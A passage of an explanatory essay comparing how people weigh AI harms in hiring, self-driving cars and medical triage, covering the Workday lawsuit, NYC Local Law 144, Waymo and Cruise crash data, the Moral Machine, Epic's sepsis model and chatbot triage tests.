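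Workday points out that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications fail whoever screens them, so applicants would report rejections from both groups even if the tools were biased. A proper test would compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because, Workday says, the data the parties exchanged contains no ages.

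Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She has not certified any class, although ITPro reported after the June ruling that a class action would go ahead. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated.

It is unusual for such a case to get this far. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* cites experts who think there have been few such lawsuits because many applicants do not know that employers use AI. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Private claims therefore matter more, and applicants can still bring them because the order did not repeal Title VII.

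Some states have gone the other way. New York wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has since January 2026 forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected traits. As Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) interprets it, a White House plan to override some state AI laws would leave states their authority over discrimination.

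### New York City's Local Law 144

Lawsuits over hiring tools come years after the tools have rejected people. New York City tries to expose discrimination earlier by making employers publish audit results. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool.

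The city's rules also require ratios for combinations of sex and race, so an audit would catch the tool in the invented example above. They don't require ratios for age or disability, which means an audit could not have tested Mobley's age claim.

Local Law 144 makes it easy for employers to avoid an audit or ignore its result. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore decide that it needs no audit. An employer that does commission one could publish a ratio of 0.4 every year, change nothing, and still comply fully, though anyone suing under another law could use the ratio as evidence.

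In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit concluding that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law ineffectively in its first two years. The department had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a technology vendor's blog, reports two complaints over the two years. Few applicants suspect a tool, so this count is weak evidence of how often tools discriminate.

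The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and enforcement may become stricter. In September 2026 it set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). A recent policy statement warned companies against using algorithms in ways that might harm workers. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, which a large employer may consider cheap.

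### Which harms people connect with which biases

Audits and lawsuits cover harms that the law already recognises. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, instead asked people which harms they would expect from biased AI in hiring and disease diagnosis. They wrote short scenarios, each from the position of one party, such as an applicant or the company. The participants were 251 students at two European universities. Most studied computer science or related subjects, and all had attended an hour's lecture on bias and harm. For two scenarios, each student chose up to two harms from a list. The researchers pooled the students' answers with ChatGPT-4's.

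For applicants, the most common answer overall was a lost opportunity. When developers had tested the system on an unrepresentative sample, 72% chose it. When the training data left some groups out, 58% chose it and 37% chose a loss of control. When the model was too simple for its task, 47% chose the loss of a service or benefit and 42% chose a lost opportunity.

When asked about harms to applicants' social groups, respondents chose harms to how others see those groups. For gaps in the training data, 47% chose stereotyping and 37% chose erasure. For a poor proxy, 50% chose demeaning people. Respondents mostly chose lost opportunity for companies as well, with 53% to 68% choosing it for four of the five kinds of bias. Here it means good candidates the company failed to hire. This gives employers a commercial reason to care about discrimination even if nobody sues, though they will rarely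 find out whom they missed.

The links between particular biases and particular harms are tentative. Each scenario received only about 16 responses. Tantalaki and colleagues used a loose threshold of p < 0.10, and none of the four hiring comparisons would have met the usual 0.05. The answers for companies did not differ reliably between kinds of bias (p = 0.41). Some respondents also chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence, so they may have misunderstood parts of the list.

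ECHO cannot show that people rank discrimination above every other danger in hiring, because each scenario described a biased system from the start. The researchers also removed society-wide harms from the list because they considered them too diffuse to trace to a particular decision in building or using a system. Employers and courts have the same difficulty tracing longer-run harms to particular decisions.

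### Shared models and disappearing jobs

One such concern is that many employers will reject the same people because they use the same model. Suppose each of ten employers advances 20% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If all ten use one model that gives the applicant the same score every time, the chance is 80%. Each employer still advances 20% of applicants, and every impact ratio can stay the same. Real employers fall between these two cases because they configure their tools differently and advertise different jobs.

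Employers could lose as well. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that several firms can make worse hires overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any of them would otherwise use. When firms judge candidates separately, one may spot someone whom another has underrated. A shared algorithm underrates the same people at every firm. But a firm acting alone still does better by adopting the more accurate tool, so it has little reason to avoid it.

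The Workday case raises a similar problem. In their request for certification, the plaintiffs argue that the company's products apply common screening logic across employers, Duane Morris reports. If they prove it, the same evidence would suggest that one product can shut a person out of many workplaces. Workday says its customers use separate features in different ways. If that is right, its software is a poor example of a shared model.

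Even then, the court would decide only whether the tools disadvantaged a protected group. An applicant whom a shared model rejects everywhere because of an odd career path or an unusual résumé layout has probably suffered as much as a victim of age bias. Discrimination law gives that person no claim unless the quirk correlates with a protected trait. Each employer can also correctly say that it made only one of the rejections.

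The loss of entry-level jobs fits the law even less well. Adverse impact is measured by comparing people who applied for the same job, so if a company gives its junior work to AI and stops advertising the posts, there are no applicants to compare. The federal age discrimination law protects workers aged 40 and over, so a 22-year-old has no age claim under it. A personnel manager can replace a biased screening tool, but someone else in the company usually decides how many juniors to employ.

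Governments have so far mostly responded to this concern by gathering information. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and the White House's framework of March 2026 recommends more federal tracking of how AI changes the workforce. Neither lets a person who cannot find a first job sue anyone over it. Employers and courts therefore have practical reasons to put discrimination first, whichever of these harms turns out to be largest.

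## Driving: why crashes come first

When a self-driving taxi hits someone, people notice at once, and the car's cameras have usually filmed it, whereas a biased hiring tool can run for years before anyone compares its results. Crash injuries are physical, sudden and sometimes fatal, and the victim may be a cyclist or a child who never chose to use the technology.

Driving, unlike hiring, also has an official record of how badly people do the same job. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's release *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* reports that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven. A company that wants to replace drivers can therefore expect people to ask whether its cars hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

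People disagree about how far a lower average crash rate would excuse the crashes that automated vehicles still cause. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complained that people expect automated vehicles to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" of tens of thousands of deaths a year. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the opposite argument, that a drug company cannot skip the rules for testing a cancer drug on the grounds that cancer would have killed people anyway. Better crash figures would not settle the disagreement, because Adkins is concerned with total deaths and the drug argument is about who may expose others to a new danger.

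### Counting miles without a death

Deaths are so rare per mile that a perfect record means little until it is very long. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is r per mile. If deaths occur independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A fleet with no deaths in n miles therefore has a 95% upper bound on its death rate of about 3/n. To match human drivers who cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, it needs:

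n = 3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100 million) = 250 million miles

As human driving gets safer, the distance grows. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives an even lower provisional rate for early 2026.

| Human rate to match (deaths per 100 million miles) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 250 million |
| 1.10 (US, 2025) | 273 million |
| 0.99 (US, first quarter of 2026) | 303 million |

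*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded from this kind of calculation that test drives alone could not prove a car safe before it went on sale, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive far enough. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has since built up the distance largely by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly the distance needed to match the 2025 rate.

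But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Counting one death raises the distance needed to match the 2025 rate from 273 million miles to about 431 million, and counting two raises it to about 572 million. Leaving out deaths that other drivers caused would make the comparison uneven, because the human rate of 1.10 includes every death, whoever was to blame.

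Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge its fatality rate. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicles, said that would take a billion miles. Human drivers would cause 11 deaths over that distance at the 2025 rate. Five or fewer deaths in a fleet would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than theirs.

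### Robotaxis and human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they give an answer sooner. Waymo publishes these rates per million miles for five metropolitan areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

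Waymo had about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. It counts crashes regardless of fault, using the reports that operators must file with NHTSA. Its researchers describe the method in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles.

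Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of total mileage in the areas where Waymo operates. They left out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark for any injury would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments do not include this correction.

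Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used a different method for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body. They read the reports of 977 incidents involving driverless or supervised automated vehicles between 2021 and 2024. They discarded about a quarter, for example because a person had been driving, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining crashes to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06, and Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

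The choice of benchmark can greatly affect the result for one city. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates human drivers' injury rate at 6.71 per million miles, while IIHS estimates it at 1.27. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably geographic, since IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets its cars use. Even against the lower rate, the IIHS study found 76% fewer injury crashes for Waymo, though this is based on only five Waymo crashes.

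The IIHS study also contains weaker results. Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% below the human rate in San Francisco, and it was slightly above the human rate in Austin, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but there were only three such crashes, and the margin of error runs from 62% below to 269% above. The study also provides little evidence about deaths. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 50 million miles, so Waymo's zero over that distance could easily be luck.

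Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no occupants to hurt. Nobody was in the car in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 66% of human drivers' crashes injured someone, compared with 28% of driverless cars' crashes. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They do not explain Waymo's low crash rate or the drop in airbag deployments, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

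Jang's comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it could cover every operator. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, whereas human drivers were in each position equally often. Driverless cars might also produce this pattern by braking too abruptly. Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact, but the data could not rule it out.

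Critics have raised several other objections:

- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues think this is a fair measure of how people actually drive, but it does not show that Waymo beats a careful driver.
- Waymo's cities have little snow, and its published comparisons leave out freeways.
- The figures combine many versions of the software. Koopman told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that a big change "might find new problems".
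- Robotaxis would partly replace professional drivers, who may be safer than average. A group called Impact NYC reported that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was higher than that of New York's for-hire fleet. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls the claim wrong, and Waymo says no public data allow a proper comparison with such drivers.

Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, answered that we don't know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars endanger people 80% to 90% less often on a wide range of measures. The reply is convincing for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates, because two quite different methods show large reductions, but we still don't know whether autonomous vehicles cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

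Neither answer covers other companies. Operators have to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and had 6 of the 14 driving skills assessed.

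### School buses and the Santa Monica crash

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo cars were driving past such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

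Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Austin asked the company to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and that Waymo refused. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order companies to act, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

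One of the incidents also involved human error. On 12 January, a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB counted six vehicles passing the bus, so five others passed it besides the Waymo.

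On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software fix had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The fleet may have met many more buses in the later period, so this does not necessarily mean the fix failed. The total count is not public, and Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

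Waymo has also pointed out that none of the Austin incidents caused a collision. It says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, whose violations in Austin exceeded 10,000 a year before the district reduced them. Because there are far more human drivers, comparing them fairly requires a rate of violations per bus encountered, which Waymo has not given. The incidents hurt nobody and add nothing to the crash statistics, but regulators investigated them because another one could kill a child.

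On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road from behind another vehicle, and her injuries were minor. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Waymo also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so on those figures the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driving. But the model only compares how the car and a human would react once the child appeared. A careful driver might have approached a school more slowly at drop-off time, and NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave there.

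### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

The previous month, Cruise had published a comparison in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over a million driverless miles, but this did little to help the company. Within seven weeks of the crash, California had suspended its driverless permits, Cruise had recalled 950 cars and its chief executive had resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues say this crash and a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test car were enough to damage public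 confidence and shut down both programmes.

Cruise's dealings with officials made its position much worse. California's motor vehicle department said the company had shown it a video that ended before the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not told officials what they might have missed. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for incomplete reports and, in a separate criminal case, admitted submitting a false report. Nobody can tell how the company would have fared if it had described the dragging at once.

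It was reasonable to give one crash so much weight. Every Cruise car ran similar software, so any of them might have pulled over with a person underneath. Such crashes were too rare for the flaw to show up in a collision rate. Regulators also rely on companies to report faults like this, so once they stopped trusting Cruise's reports, they had less reason to trust its averages.

### The Moral Machine

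For several years the best-known ethical question about driverless cars was whom they should kill when a crash is unavoidable. It comes from the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put a version online, called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked them to choose whether to save, for example, its passengers or the people on a crossing.

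Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues (2018) collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories for *The Moral Machine experiment*, published in *Nature*. People generally preferred to save humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

Engineers thought the question of whom a car should hit was a distraction. Andrew Chatham, who worked on the Google project that became Waymo, told *The Guardian* in 2016 that its cars had never had to make such a choice and that the answer would almost always be to brake. De Freitas and colleagues (2020) added in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that a car would have trouble recognising such a dilemma, and that the dilemma assumes a car without enough control to avoid two people still has enough to choose which one it hits.

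The fatal Uber crash supports the engineers, because no ranking of whose life mattered most would have prevented it. The NTSB found that the test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone.

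Three of the Moral Machine's researchers, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, defended the study of driverless-car ethics in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2019). They compared the cars' choices to bull bars, which some drivers fit to the front of their vehicles and which protect the people inside but make collisions worse for pedestrians. Nobody can say which pedestrian would have lived without the bar, but the bars still change who dies. A driverless car similarly shifts a little risk each time it moves away from a lorry and towards a cyclist. Over billions of miles, those choices could affect who gets hurt even if no car ever faces a dilemma.

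This is a good reason to examine how cars distribute risk, but a weaker reason to poll people on whether a car should kill the old or the young. An engineer setting the distance between a car and a cyclist needs crash probabilities, but visitors to the Moral Machine chose between outcomes that were certain. A German government commission also said in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by personal characteristics such as age or sex. Regulators can still use the poll to learn which rules the public is likely to resist.

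The dispute over whether to focus on trolley problems or ordinary crashes resembles the larger one about long-run and immediate AI harms. Trolley problems were a dramatic possibility that forced people to think about values, while ordinary failures were already killing people. But a driverless car in a trolley problem would kill a few people at most, and such cases are probably very rare. People who worry about AI catastrophe think it could kill billions and may be fairly likely. The engineers' success in the driving dispute is therefore weak evidence about which AI harms should take priority.

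### Unequal detection, fleet-wide faults and lost skill

Self-driving cars can also detect some groups of pedestrians less reliably than others. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) found that standard image-recognition models detected pedestrians with lighter skin about five percentage points more often than those with darker skin. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Both studies tested research models that worked from camera images. Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light and depends much less on skin colour, though a small child is still a smaller target for these sensors.

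Nobody can yet say whether robotaxis injure some groups more than others. Waymo reports only seven crashes that injured pedestrians, too few to compare groups, and does not break them down by the pedestrians' age or skin colour.

Unfairness ranks lower in driving than in hiring partly because preventing crashes can help everyone at once. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people in each of two equal-sized groups, and a robotaxi fleet cuts the total to 14 but injures one group twice as often as the other. The worse-off group then has about nine injuries, which is still 91% fewer than before. It has a legitimate complaint, but going back to human drivers would make it much worse off. In hiring, by contrast, giving one applicant an interview usually means another does not get one. Fixing a detector that misses children also prevents crashes, so reducing unfairness and preventing crashes rarely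 conflict.

Long-run concerns about driving mostly involve many cars failing together. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that when a power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other vehicles. An attacker could do more damage. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

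Counting miles without a death offers little protection against many cars crashing at once, because the calculation assumes that deaths occur independently. If a faulty update or an attack made a thousand cars accelerate on the same afternoon, hundreds of millions of earlier safe miles would have given no warning. ISO 26262 has the same weakness, because engineers using it grade a fault by what it could do in one vehicle.

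Fleet-wide failure gets less attention than individual crashes, largely because it has not yet killed anyone and the fleets are small. The New Republic counts fewer than 4,000 robotaxis in the United States among 285 million registered vehicles. The danger will grow with the fleets, and Waymo reportedly plans to expand its own to 20,000. Releasing each update to a few cars first would limit both ordinary and large faults, but it would not stop an attacker who could reach every car.

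The loss of driving skill is a more distant concern. People who rarely drive may be unable to take over when the automation fails, but robotaxis are still so few that almost all Americans drive as much as before. A more immediate problem is partial automation in privately owned cars, which steers and brakes but needs a driver to watch the road. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony makes drivers less attentive and that many trust the system too much. These drivers may not be ready to take over when the car needs them to, even though they still know how to drive.

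## Medical triage: why missed emergencies come first, and where bias enters

In medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, the error people fear most is usually a failure to act, whereas in driving it is a collision. Under-triage means rating an urgent case as less urgent than it is, such as telling someone with a heart attack to see a doctor next week. Over-triage is the reverse, such as sending someone with a sore throat to an emergency department. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, call the risks asymmetric. Under-triage can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly uses up health care resources.

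### How likely an emergency has to be

Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency. If staff do not escalate the case, the expected cost is p × C_under, where C_under is the cost of a missed emergency. If they do escalate it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over, where C_over is the cost of a needless escalation. Escalating is the better choice when:

(1 − p) × C_over < p × C_under

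which rearranges to:

p > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless escalation, the threshold for escalating is a 1 ÷ 51 chance of an emergency, or about 2%. A nurse following this rule would escalate a patient with a 3% chance of a heart attack, even though 97 of every 100 such patients turn out not to have one. Many false alarms therefore don't by themselves show that a triage system is bad. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, and a hospital might choose 20 or 200 depending on how much worse it judges a missed emergency to be.

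Staff shortages raise the threshold for escalation. In a full department, a needless escalation takes a bed or a physician's time from another patient who may be seriously ill. If that makes a needless escalation five times as harmful, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%. Patients with a 5% risk then have to wait, though staff would have seen them at once on a quiet night.

Alarm fatigue, in which staff who hear too many false alarms begin to ignore them, has a similar effect. Suppose a sensitive setting flags 90 of every 100 emergencies, but staff act on only half of the alerts and so catch 45. If a stricter setting flags only 70 but staff act on nine in ten alerts, they catch 63, so the stricter setting is safer even though the software misses more emergencies.

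### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals often use alarms to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means that when a patient who developed sepsis was compared with one who did not, the first had the higher score only 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

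Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Under the 50-to-1 rule, a hospital could accept that many false alarms, so the missed cases were the more serious failure.

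Epic disputed the results, partly over what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A physician who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help.

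Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and hospitals can tune this version to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, with each version set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
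|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version's correct warnings typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or tests that suggested they suspected sepsis. But these accuracy figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the software had the blood count it needs. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The study also wasn't designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

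False alarms remain a problem. The software recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. About 3% to 5% of alerts are therefore correct, which is above the 2% threshold. Yet *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts for every true one and describes that rate as probably unsustainable in routine care. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number without making the remaining ones much more accurate.

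The weaker model is also still in use. In August 2025, Epic counted more than 100 health care organisations on the first version and 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, on the second.

### Asking a chatbot whether to go to hospital

Hospital software alerts a clinician, but a chatbot advises patients directly, often before they have decided whether to see one. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

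OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. To test it, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each one 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, but never an emergency department.

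The 52% figure comes from four patient descriptions covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood. It therefore doesn't measure the share of all emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of the chatbot's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. It seems to be weaker on conditions that are becoming dangerous but don't yet look dramatic. In one answer it identified an early sign that the asthma patient was not breathing well enough, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

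In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same four emergencies, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. They varied the wording of the cases and how the models had to answer.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
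| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage fell into the 24-to-48-hour category. But many of them told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high or they could not take one. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers judged this advice safe, and did not agree that the asthma cases clearly needed an emergency department. The original test had also forbidden the chatbot to ask questions, which a triage nurse would do.

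These are good reasons to distrust the 52%, but they don't show that the chatbots are safe. Conditional advice works only if a frightened patient can carry out the check and then acts on the result. As *CARE-Bench* points out, a single-message test also can't show whether a chatbot changes its advice when the patient mentions something new.

Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, 4 of 50 responses from ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency, as did 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 from Grok 4.1. Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't help much in catching these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 psychiatric emergencies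 and reported high confidence every time.

Human triage is also imperfect. Sax and colleagues (2023) studied 5.3 million visits to Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California, where nurses sorted patients on a standard five-level scale. The nurses gave a high priority to only 66% of the patients who went on to need a life-stabilising intervention. This figure isn't directly comparable with the chatbot results, because the nurses saw real patients, many of whom got worse later, while the chatbots read tidy descriptions. But it means a tool that misses some emergencies could still improve on human triage.

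There is little evidence so far on what happens to people who follow the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17%, but the studies defined under-triage differently. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the AI, though they were probably too small to detect rare deaths.

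### When bias is a missed diagnosis

The best-known case of bias in medical software involved a slower kind of triage, choosing patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined commercial software that American health systems used to make this choice. The software, which did not take race into account, predicted the cost of each patient's care and used the prediction as a measure of need.

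But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that put patients forward automatically, they had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that requiring both groups to be equally ill to qualify would have raised the Black share of those selected from 18% to 47%. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

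The original software predicted cost well for both groups, so a developer who checked only those predictions would have found little wrong. But it failed as a way to find the sickest patients, because it selected healthier people over sicker ones. This is under-triage, which would be a safety failure even if nobody had recorded the patients' race. Epic's use of billing codes had a similar flaw, because both developers used a financial record as a proxy for illness.

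In cases like these, the same fix makes a system both safer and fairer. Replacing a bad measure of need helps identify more sick people, and most of the additional patients come from the group the old measure overlooked. Collecting better data on patients for whom a model is less accurate has the same effect.

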